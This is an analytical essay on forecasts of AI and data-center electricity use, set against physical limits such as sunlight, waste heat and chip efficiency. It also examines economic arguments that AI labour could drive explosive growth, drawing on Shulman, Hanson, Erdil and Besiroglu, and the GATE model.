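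The forecast seems to rest on how processors improved between 1971 and 2019, when a processor's instructions per second grew roughly as the two-thirds power of the bits it switched per second. Ten times the instructions therefore took about 32 times the switching, and every switch uses energy. This pattern applies to making one processor faster, but AI companies have added computing power largely by buying more chips, and ten copies of the same chip do ten times the work with ten times the switching. According to other slides in the same presentation, GPUs and specialised chips push the energy limit further into the future. The Semiconductor Research Corporation was also asking for an extra $3.4 billion a year in federal research money, which gave it a reason to stress the danger.

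### Why growth resumed

Data center electricity use has risen since the flat decade. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 2.4 times the 2018 figure from Masanet and colleagues, an average rise of 13% a year, though some of the increase may come from differences in method. The researchers hadn't assumed that efficiency would hold demand down forever. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), they urged governments to extend the trend with stricter standards and more research.

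In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae had also warned that other forecasters overestimated future savings and wrongly assumed that past electricity use could predict the next decade. He was right about this, although his own totals were too high.

Some of the savings were available only once, such as those from moving servers out of badly cooled rooms and into giant modern data centers. At a PUE of 1.2, even perfect cooling and power delivery would save only another 17% of a data center's electricity.

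AI then brought much more power-hungry servers. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text query. Major AI providers also reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier.

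Future growth depends on these heavier uses. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, points out that the electricity data centers use now could generate more text than all the world's adults could read. By a rough calculation, at 0.3 watt-hours for a 500-token answer, 485 TWh would produce about 300,000 words a day for every adult, which would take some 20 hours to read. If agents prove less useful than AI companies hope, much of the forecast demand may never appear.

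### Projections to 2030 and 2035

The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, which means growth of 14% a year from 2025. A year earlier, its *Energy demand from AI* forecast 945 TWh. Shortages are holding back faster growth, and the one in high-bandwidth memory should last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA sees more room for a surprise after 2030, once new factories have relieved the shortages.

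The IEA's 2025 edition gives a central figure of about 1,200 TWh for 2035, and its other cases range from roughly 700 to 1,700 TWh. The central figure implies that growth slows from 15% a year this decade to 5% a year after 2030.

Forecasts of data centers' electricity use in the United States are higher relative to the size of the grid. In a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that this use would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, an increase of 13% to 27% a year.

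| Forecast | Covers | Year | Electricity or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 edition | World, all data centers | 2030 | 950 TWh, about 3% of the total |
| IEA, 2025 edition | World, all data centers | 2035 | 1,200 TWh (700–1,700) |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | US, all data centers | 2028 | 325–580 TWh |
| Projection cited by Watten and colleagues | US, all data centers | 2030 | 9–17% of US electricity |
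| Epoch AI's working assumption | US, AI only | 2030 | 100 GW of capacity |

Epoch AI's figure, 100 GW of capacity in the United States alone, is the highest. AI data centers' average power in 2025 was about 60% of their capacity at the end of that year. At the same ratio, 100 GW of capacity would average about 60 GW, compared with 53 GW for the whole world if AI-focused use triples, as the IEA expects. In either case, the world total in 2030 stays far below any global limit, but particular grids come under strain. The IEA expects the United States to use more electricity for data centers by the end of the decade than for making aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined.

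### Aschenbrenner's path to 100 gigawatts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much faster growth in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He extended the trend in training compute and concluded that the largest training cluster would need ten times as much power every two years. By about 2030, it would draw 100 GW, more than 20% of American electricity production, and cost over $1 trillion. He thought American natural gas could supply the power.

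The table compares his path with Epoch AI's record of the size of the largest AI data center, which has doubled about every ten months. The figures for 2024 and after 2026 are extrapolated at that pace.

| Year | Aschenbrenner (GW) | Largest site (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2030 | 100 | 35 |

So far he has been about right. But tenfold growth every two years requires a doubling every seven months, and the record for the largest site has been growing more slowly. At its present pace, it would reach 100 GW in early 2032. The largest site is also an imperfect measure of the largest cluster, because a company could join several sites for one training run or use only part of a site.

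The last step, to a 100 GW cluster, is much harder than the ones before. At van Berkel's $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would cost $3.5 trillion to $6 trillion. It would also need more power than all the plants the US would build in five years at the rate planned for 2026, which would together produce about 85 GW on average.

All American data centers together could more plausibly use 20% of US electricity, or about 103 GW on average at present generation. They would reach that level around 2030 if their use kept growing at the highest rate in the Lawrence Berkeley range, and around 2036 at the lowest rate. Aschenbrenner's forecast for a single cluster in 2030 therefore looks very unlikely, but his forecast for the grid might be only a few years early.

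### Matching all other electricity use by 2050

Nachtrieb and Smith extend growth much further, to about 2050, when they calculate that AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined. They assume that growth continues at 15% a year, its average over the last five years. They say AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, their starting point, but that is the share of all data centers, including those that run websites and company software.

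Their own growth rates give a later date. Data centers would have to grow 66-fold relative to all other uses, which are themselves growing 2.9% a year:

ln(66) ÷ (0.15 − 0.029) = 35 years, or about 2059

The formula compounds growth continuously, so its rate of 0.15 equals 16.2% a year. The result is close to 2050 only if other uses of electricity stop growing, which gives 2052.

Counting only AI-focused data centers could make the date later or earlier, depending on how fast they grow. They used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and at the same 15% annual growth rate they would match all other uses around 2069. But they are growing faster than that, and at 25% a year, the pace the IEA expects until 2030, they would match all other uses around 2052. A date near 2050 is therefore conceivable, but it would require about 25 years of growth at a rate the IEA expects for only five.

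Electricity generation would also have to reach more than five times today's level by 2059. It would then be growing 9% a year, almost twice the rate that 2025's new plants would allow.

### Planetary limits in 60 to 70 years

The same paper claims that after about 60 years of 15% growth, demand would equal all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, and that after 67 years, waste heat would bring the surface to boiling point.

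These dates start from 633 exajoules a year, which is all the energy people produce. The calculation therefore applies the growth rate of data centers to cars, boilers and steelworks. By the authors' own figures, world energy consumption has grown only about 2.1% a year since 1964. Starting instead from the 1.75 exajoules that data centers used in 2025 adds 39 years to every date:

| Limit | Years from all energy use | Years from data centers' use |
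|---|---|---|
| All sunlight the Earth intercepts | 60 | 100 |
| Surface at 100°C | 67 | 106 |
| The Sun's whole output | 204 | 243 |

Nachtrieb and Smith's simple formula has the oceans' deuterium running out in about 147 years, or around 2170. Starting the formula from data centers alone moves the date to about 2210. They also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows 15% a year and all other energy use grows 2%. The deuterium lasts until about 2200 in that simulation, which supports the later dates.

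In the simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, sooner than the 100 years in the table, because real panels convert only part of the light. After about 78 years of 15% growth from 2024, data centers would need more electricity than 20%-efficient panels on all the world's land could supply.

If the limit on waste heat is 1% of intercepted sunlight instead of boiling point, data centers growing at 15% a year would reach it in 61 to 69 years, depending on how much heat their power stations waste. The published figure of 67 years is about right for a habitable planet, but only because two large errors nearly cancel.

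Nachtrieb and Smith treat growth as a fixed input, so their dates are not evidence that the growth is likely, and they don't account for factors that could slow it. The paper lists several, including more expensive electricity, more efficient hardware, and a shortage of human-written text for training, which some researchers expect by 2032.

### Working back from AI labour

The forecasts so far start from present use and extend it. Another method starts from the work that AI might do. Suppose an agent processes 12 million tokens to do what an office worker does in eight hours. Reported uses of agents for financial analysis suggest a range of about 7 to 30 million. The price of those tokens then leads to an estimate of the electricity:

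1. At $1.40 per million tokens, the day's work costs $16.80.
2. About 60% of the price, or $10, covers the cost of running the service.
3. Electricity is about 12% of that cost, or $1.20.
4. At 6 cents per kWh, $1.20 buys 20 kWh.

If AI did the work of a billion people for 250 days a year, it would use about 5,000 TWh a year. That is 16% of the world's electricity and ten times what all data centers used in 2025. Data centers would use that much by about 2042 if their demand grew 15% a year, or by about 2034 if it grew 30% a year. Doing the work of all of the roughly 3.6 billion people with jobs would take 18,000 TWh a year, more than half of the world's electricity.

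Electricity supply could slow a sudden switch to AI labour. World electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025. Four more years of the same growth, if all of it went to AI, would power the equivalent of about 640 million workers, fewer than one in five of the world's workers.

The number of tokens per worker is the least certain input to this estimate. Today's agents mostly do work that is easy to divide into steps and check, while research or management might take many more attempts and much more context. If matching one worker took 100 million tokens a day, AI doing the work of a billion people would need 42,000 TWh of electricity a year, more than the world generates.

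Other evidence suggests that the 20 kWh estimate is too high. It implies 6 joules per token, nearly three times the 2.2 joules per token for a typical ChatGPT answer. Yet most of an agent's tokens are text it has already processed, which should take less energy to read again. Van Berkel's cost figures also put electricity at 5% to 8% of a data center's total cost instead of 12%, which would lower the estimate to 8 to 13 kWh. Running a brain-equivalent 1e15 FLOP/s for eight hours on present hardware would use 8 kWh, so the two approaches roughly agree.

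The result is still far above the 22 watts of a ChatGPT-like instance running at 10 tokens a second, which would use less than 0.2 kWh in an eight-hour working day. The difference comes mostly from the token count, because that instance would process only 288,000 tokens in that time.

Estimating energy use from prices has another weakness. If competition halved the price of tokens, the estimated electricity use would halve too, even if the chips drew the same power. Direct measurements of energy per completed task would be much better evidence, but AI companies publish little about it.

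### Dates under two growth rates

The final table starts from the 55 GW that all data centers used in 2025, holds each supply limit at its present size, and applies two annual growth rates. The 15% rate is close to the 17% growth in 2025 and the 14% a year that the IEA expects until 2030. The 30% rate is the IEA's forecast for AI servers. Starting from AI's 17.6 GW alone would delay reaching each limit by eight years at 15% growth and four years at 30%.

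Present growth is a guide only to the dates in the first few rows. If data centers instead used 1,200 TWh in 2035, as in the IEA's central case, and their use then grew 5% a year, it wouldn't reach today's world electricity generation until about 2102. The dates for sunlight and waste heat are best read as the earliest that steady growth at these rates would allow.

| Limit | Power (W) | Date at 15% a year | Date at 30% a year |
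|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity, 2025 | 5.2e11 | 2041 | 2034 |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.6e12 | 2055 | 2041 |
| All present energy, as electricity | 7.3e12 | 2060 | 2044 |
| Solar panels on a tenth of the land | 5.4e14 | 2091 | 2060 |
| Waste heat at 1% of sunlight | 1.7e15 | 2099 | 2064 |
| Solar panels on all land | 5.4e15 | 2107 | 2069 |
| All sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1.7e17 | 2132 | 2082 |
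| The Sun's whole output | 3.8e26 | 2286 | 2164 |

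## How counts of AI workers are used to argue for explosive growth

On 2026 hardware, the world's present electricity could run about 3.6 billion brain-equivalents of 1e15 FLOP/s each, roughly one for every person with a job. Some economists and AI researchers use counts like this to argue that AI could cause explosive growth, in which world output rises by 30% a year or more. Output now takes about 15 years to double, which is just under 5% a year. The argument goes like this:

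1. Energy and chips are plentiful enough to run billions of AI systems, and eventually far more.
2. Each system can do a person's job.
3. Labour is the main input that investment can't multiply today. A company can buy more machines, but the world can't buy more people. AI would remove that limit.
4. Output could then grow as fast as the economy can build AI systems, robots and factories.

Its defenders add that physical limits are too far away to stop such growth early.

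### Shulman's million watts per person

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman estimates how many AI workers and robots solar energy could power. People use about 1e13 watts, while about 2e17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains. The same power could instead run 10,000 robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does. Shulman lists the brains and the robots together, but either would use the whole million watts.

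At $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, one person's 50,000 brain-equivalents would do about $44 billion of work. Shulman puts the figure at more than $50 billion. The calculation uses today's wages and isn't a forecast of income. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of a piece of toast.

A million watts for each of 8 billion people is 8e15 watts. Generating that much on land alone would require covering every continent with 30%-efficient solar panels, so Shulman suggests floating some panels at sea and moving computers into space. Covering a tenth of the land with 20%-efficient panels would give each person 67,000 watts, or about 3,400 brain-equivalents.

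The count depends even more on how much power one AI worker needs. The table divides a million watts by several estimates of that power from earlier sections.

| AI worker | Average watts | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, chips at the 16-bit CMOS ceiling | 3.4 | 290,000 |
| As efficient as a brain (Shulman) | 20 | 50,000 |
| ChatGPT-like instance at 10 tokens a second | 22 | 45,000 |
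| Agent that does one working day's tasks every 24 hours | 830 | 1,200 |
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, 2026 hardware | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Brain at 1e16 FLOP/s, 2026 hardware | 10,000 | 100 |

A count of AI workers that assumes today's chip efficiency could be hundreds of times too low if chips become much more efficient. It could also be too high, because nobody knows whether software running at 1e15 FLOP/s can do a whole job, and a ChatGPT-like instance can't replace most workers.

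### From more chips to more researchers

Shulman made a similar count for AI research in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said chip factories were producing tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each GPU could run a mind as good as the best human researchers, that mind would work 168 hours a week and might do the work of 40 or more current employees. The research workforce would then grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

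He also argues that such a workforce could multiply itself. Over one period of computing history, the computation a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research effort needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase is about 4.2, so each doubling of research effort brought almost five doublings of computation per dollar. If the researchers are themselves computer programs, better chips also mean more researchers, and each round of progress can finish sooner than the one before.

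The loop can't continue indefinitely. A 200-fold improvement in CMOS efficiency is fewer than eight doublings of FLOP/J, though chips could still become cheaper after that. Shulman accepts that any input the AI systems can't provide would eventually become a bottleneck.

The history of computing only weakly supports the idea that adding compute is like adding workers. Shulman estimates that doubling compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. He argues that this is because computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks and, until recently, performed far less computation in total than human brains. These points explain why growth hasn't accelerated yet, but they don't show that AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the argument has to assume.

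### Hanson's copied minds

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different kind of worker, a human brain simulated on a computer. Engineers would first scan the brain in enough detail to record every part of each neuron. Building one such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

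Hanson reasons that faster growth has to come from labour because every other input is too small. Farming, mining, energy and construction each make up only a few percent of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would do little for the total. Wages make up about two-thirds of income. Copied minds would speed up growth for three reasons:

- Factories can make a computer much faster than parents and schools can raise a worker.
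- The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would fall at that faster rate too.
- A larger computer industry would improve computers faster.

None of this requires the machines to be more intelligent than people.

Hanson estimates the speed from past growth. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and every 900 years after the invention of farming. The industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. He concludes that another such transition would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. His own figures give longer times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

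Two past transitions are very little evidence for a third. Hanson may have been less sure than the article suggests, since he wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that its opening was bolder than his last draft. The formal model in his earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives much slower growth. Machines in the model first make human workers more productive and later replace them. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson took to be 40%.

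Simulated copies of human brains would also need far more energy than Shulman's brain-equivalents. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons takes 1e18 FLOP/s. That would require a million watts on 2026 hardware, so Shulman's whole energy budget for one person would run only one copy.

### Labour that investment can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set out the economics behind the third step. In their main model, output depends on technology, A, and on everything that investment can add to, K:

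output = A × K^β

If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. At present K includes machines and buildings but not people, so adding more of it brings smaller and smaller gains. Once K also includes AI workers, β should be close to 1. Investment can also pay for research, which raises A, though each advance is harder than the last. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + r > 1

where r is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises 1%. An estimate from American data puts r at about 0.32, so β has to exceed only 0.68.

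Their second model leaves out technological progress altogether. Explosive growth then requires AI workers to be cheap enough for people's savings to pay for a rapidly growing number of them:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the fraction of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for a brain-equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s costs about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% would be enough for explosive growth. At 1e16 FLOP/s the hardware costs $150,000, so people would have to save everything they produced. They agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in the second case at 2023 prices, but they expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years.

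The $15,000 also seems low for a complete data center. Van Berkel's figure of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt comes to $35,000 to $60,000 for each brain-equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s. At those prices, the required savings rate is 36% to 53%. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40%, but most countries save much less. The model also leaves out the cost of robots and assumes equipment hardly wears out. The result therefore depends on chips becoming several times cheaper, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the energy supply.

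A subtler objection is that people might not want all the extra output. More workers normally means more consumers, so if a country doubles its population, its output may double while everyone stays as rich as before. AI workers wouldn't consume anything, so all the extra output would have to go to the same number of people, who might not want ten times as much of everything they have now. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people today would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. That seems right for roughly the first hundredfold increase in output.

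### How much room the physical limits leave

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits such as the speed of light and the Landauer limit are "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. In their first calculation, computers on Earth could perform 1e40 FLOP a year. At about 1e23 FLOP a year per brain, that would support 1e17 virtual workers, 10 million times the world's population. Their second calculation assumes that each new worker uses as much energy as a person does now, including heating, transport and goods. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, so the number of workers could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude.

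The first figure requires very advanced hardware. A total of 1e40 FLOP a year is 50 times *GATE*'s central cap. Chips at the 4-bit CMOS ceiling would need 6e16 watts to reach that total, more than twice the sunlight that falls on land. The second figure needs no better chips, but its upper end would use nearly all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. If waste heat from fusion or fission were capped at 1% of that sunlight, energy use could grow only 80-fold.

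Even 80-fold growth would be enough for their conclusion, because they count growth as explosive if output exceeds its previous record by 30% in a single year. The table shows how long different amounts of room for growth would last if energy use grew at the same rate as output.

| Room for growth | At 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-fold | 17 years | 6 years | 6 months |
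| 1,000-fold | 26 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 10,000-fold | 35 years | 13 years | 13 months |

Distance from the physical limits therefore supports the claim that growth could reach 30% a year, but gives little reason to think it could last. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Pueyo expects superintelligent machines to loosen the limits on energy at first, but thinks that much faster growth could soon reach the new limits. Shulman doesn't dispute this. He thinks the energy system could eventually double in about a month, and he expects the economy to expand until it runs short of natural resources or capacity to release heat.

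Erdil and Besiroglu treat ordinary shortages of land, energy and capital as a separate and more serious obstacle. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of population. A simple rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, partly because built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They call this obstacle, regulation and slow automation each "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

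### Forethought's totals and effective compute

Forethought uses the bounds to ask how far AI progress could go in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware.

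| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 |
| More chips, powered by energy on Earth | 5 |
| **Total on Earth** | **23** |
| Energy from the whole Sun | 9 more |
| **Total with all sunlight** | **32** |

Energy contributes least to the total on Earth because AI already uses a noticeable share of the world's electricity, and sunlight limits how far the supply can grow. No comparable limit on software is known. Energy would contribute the most only if people collected the Sun's whole output.

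The 12 orders of magnitude for software come from comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A person's brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning (1e15 FLOP/s for about 30 years).
2. Forethought assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, the training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's.
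3. Brains aren't the limit either, since people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.
4. The range is therefore 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Most of this is guesswork. Sharma estimates the training compute of a leading 2026 model at 3e26 FLOP, and if such a model matched a person, the gap in the second step would be only 2.5 orders of magnitude. The third step is even less certain, because nobody has measured how much better a learning method could be than a brain.

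The 12 orders of magnitude also describe training, so they can't be used to count workers. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2e12 FLOP/s at 10 tokens a second. If better software cut that by 12 orders of magnitude, the model would run on two operations a second, which is absurd. Better training might produce smaller or more capable models, but the number of AI workers would still depend mainly on the total physical FLOP/s.

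New software can run on every existing chip at once, as Shulman pointed out to Patel, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. An intelligence explosion driven by software could therefore begin without new power stations. Forethought cautions that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

### From possibility to speed

A high limit doesn't show how fast growth could approach it, so Shulman also gives evidence on speed from biology and payback times. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. An AI chip costs about $30,000, which a worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If the chip could do that worker's job, it would earn the price of another chip in less than two weeks of continuous work.

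Chip prices would rise if factories had to expand that quickly. Shulman notes that the chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 but about $70 billion of revenue, because it expects to use its machines for many years. Recovering the whole cost in one year would make each chip much more expensive. He thinks the value of AI labour would cover the higher price, which is plausible while AI workers are scarce and earn high wages, but less so once their wages fall.

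Human decisions could also slow growth, as the Texas pause on data centers did. Shulman replies that a place willing to allow construction could become so rich, or so powerful militarily, that others would have to follow. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where a country that refuses to build reactors loses only somewhat cheaper electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Both arguments still allow for a delay of some years, and Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to a significant slowdown if they feared one another's growth.

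### Work that more workers can't speed up

Some work has to happen in order, or takes a fixed time however many people do it. If a fraction w of a project's time is unavoidable waiting, n times as many workers can speed it up at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/n)

If waiting takes up 10% of a project's time, a billion researchers could finish it no more than ten times as fast. Shulman raises the same problem, using the example of a crystal that takes a fixed number of days to grow. He answers that laboratories can run many experiments at once and that simulations can replace some of them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that engineers could also find materials that don't need the wait. Shulman says he hasn't found a process that would stop fast growth, and invites others to suggest one. That isn't strong evidence that none exists, since some processes, such as studies of how a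 treatment affects people over decades, would be hard to shorten.

This objection is stronger against rapid discovery than against rapid construction. An economy can grow by building more of the factories it already knows how to build. Japan, for example, produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people. In Binder's model, a two-year construction delay slowed growth considerably but left it well above 30% a year.

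Other tasks might stay with humans because AI can't do them or because customers prefer people. Economists call the resulting drag a Baumol effect: as machines make most things cheap, the remaining tasks take up more of the economy and hold back the total. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could still rise if AI did unlimited amounts of everything else and people moved to the remaining tasks:

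increase in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. It is below 1 when tasks depend on each other.

| Tasks left to humans | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold |

Even an eightfold increase would count as explosive if it happened within about eight years, but over 20 years it would average only 11% a year. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, about one for every 36 people with jobs. Chip production and power supply would have to grow enormously before the formula could apply.

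Growth in total output might also do little for most people. Pueyo suggests that output could soar through trade in online services while food stayed limited by land and other natural resources. If machines competed for those resources, food prices could rise faster than poor people's incomes. Shulman expects ordinary taxes and public spending to prevent poverty, because if output rose hundreds of times over, even today's rates of redistribution would make people hundreds of times richer. This depends on governments continuing to redistribute, and on the economy producing more food and housing as well as more computation.

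## Energy as a bottleneck in models of explosive growth

Energy can hold back an automated economy in the same way as tasks that AI can't do. If the energy supply stayed fixed while everything else grew 100-fold, output might rise less than fourfold or almost 80-fold, depending on how easily the economy can replace energy with other inputs. Economists' models of AI mostly leave energy out, so the growth rates they predict depend on power stations keeping pace with chips and robots.

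### Output when energy is fixed

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. Call energy E, and combine everything else (workers, machines and AI systems) into X. A common choice is the constant-elasticity form, or CES:

output = [s × E^ρ + (1 − s) × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output, E and X are multiples of today's levels, and s is energy's share of total cost today. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which means that if energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other inputs, firms use about σ% less of it for each unit of those inputs. At σ = 0 every machine needs a fixed amount of energy, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes E^s × X^(1 − s).

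Energy's share of cost is fairly small. *GATE* uses an electricity price of 10 cents per kWh and puts world output at about $110 trillion. At that price, the world's electricity costs about 3% of output. Fuel for vehicles, heating and industry probably brings the total to between 5% and 10%.

Suppose that share is 5%, energy stays at today's level and X grows 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3:

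1. ρ = (0.3 − 1)/0.3 = −2.33.
2. The term for energy is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.
3. The term for everything else is 0.95 × 100^(−2.33) = 0.00002, which is small enough to ignore.
4. Output is 0.05^(−0.43) = 3.6 times today's.

| Elasticity | Output, energy 5% of cost | Output, energy 10% of cost | Output with unlimited X, energy 5% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.7 | 53-fold | 32-fold | 1,090-fold |
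| 1 | 79-fold | 63-fold | no limit |

Energy can be important even when its share of cost is small. At an elasticity of 0.3, that share would rise from 5% to almost 100%, because an extra machine would be nearly worthless without power to run it. Energy would become about 70 times more expensive relative to other goods, or roughly $7 per kWh. With everything else fixed at today's level, free, unlimited energy would raise output by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 13% at 0.7.

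The elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 are illustrations, because the estimates behind these growth models concern labour and machines and do not measure how well other inputs replace energy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for replacing labour with capital in the United States. *GATE* uses the same range to set its elasticity between labour tasks, with a default of about 0.6.

The elasticity for energy probably depends on how much time people have to adapt. An existing chip needs a certain amount of power, and extra chips can't make up for a missing power line. Over ten years, companies can insulate buildings, replace furnaces and design chips that do more with each joule. A value near 0.3 or lower is therefore more believable for the next year or two, and a higher one for the next few decades.

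### When fixed energy would stop acceleration

Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth keeps accelerating if a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can expand raises output by more than 0.68%. If investment can't expand the energy supply, the increase in output is 1% multiplied by the non-energy share of costs. With energy at 5% of costs, output rises by 0.95%, and the acceleration would stop only if energy's share reached 32%.

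With an elasticity of substitution of 1, energy's share never changes, so fixed energy would never stop explosive growth. The share reaches 32% after output has grown 76-fold if the elasticity is 0.7, but after output has little more than doubled if it is 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu's result therefore holds only if the elasticity is fairly high or if investment can increase the energy supply.

### GATE's limit on usable compute

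*GATE* limits computation directly instead of treating energy as an input. If Q is the compute that companies have installed and C is the cap of 2e38 FLOP a year, which comes from a limit on waste heat, then

usable compute = Q ÷ (Q/C + 1)

| Installed compute | Share of it that is usable | Usable compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of C | 99% | 0.99% of C |
| 10% of C | 91% | 9.1% of C |
| Equal to C | 50% | 50% of C |
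| 10 times C | 9% | 91% of C |

The function has almost no effect until installed compute is within a factor of ten or so of the cap, which is a very long way from the amount in 2026:

1. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 chip.)
2. *GATE* counts 3e22 FLOP a year for each H100, which gives 4.8e29.
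3. Capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. One more year at that pace gives 1.6e30 FLOP a year by the end of 2026.
4. The cap is about 130 million times higher.

The function therefore removes less than one part in 100 million of 2026 compute. It would also fail to reflect an electricity shortage. At 1e12 FLOP/J, 1.6e30 FLOP a year takes about 50 GW. If compute capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became 29% more efficient each year, by the middle of 2031 AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. The function would then remove less than two parts in a million. Shortages of turbines, memory and grid connections will probably slow AI before that, but the function doesn't represent them either.

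### Energy in the rest of GATE

*GATE* uses the price of energy only to estimate how cheap computing could become. It multiplies the CMOS ceiling of 5e15 FLOP/J by the joules a dollar could buy if electricity fell to 1 cent per kWh. This gives about 1e24 FLOP per dollar, or 1e23 a year over ten years, which is 100,000 times better than today. The calculation assumes that the whole dollar goes to electricity and none to the chip. It also assumes that the price stays at 1 cent however much electricity AI uses, although a tenfold increase in demand could easily push it up.

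Users can add a fixed input to *GATE*'s production function, meant for land or natural resources. Its exponent can range from 0 to 0.3, but the default is 0, which removes the input. At 0.3, a 100-fold increase in all other inputs would raise output only 25-fold. This slows growth severely but doesn't cap output, because the elasticity of substitution between the fixed input and the others is still 1. A user who thinks energy is hard to replace can't express that by changing the exponent.

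With its default settings, *GATE* makes adding compute at a rate that would double the stock in a year about ten times as expensive as adding it slowly. This penalty reflects the one and a half to two years it takes to build a chip factory. It could also represent slow power-plant construction, but it depends only on how fast compute grows, so it would be the same for a country with spare electricity as for one with none.

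*GATE* limits heat from computing to 1% of the Earth's heat budget, but it doesn't limit heat from the factories, vehicles and robots that the AI systems would run. If those used as much energy as the computers, total waste heat would be twice the intended limit.

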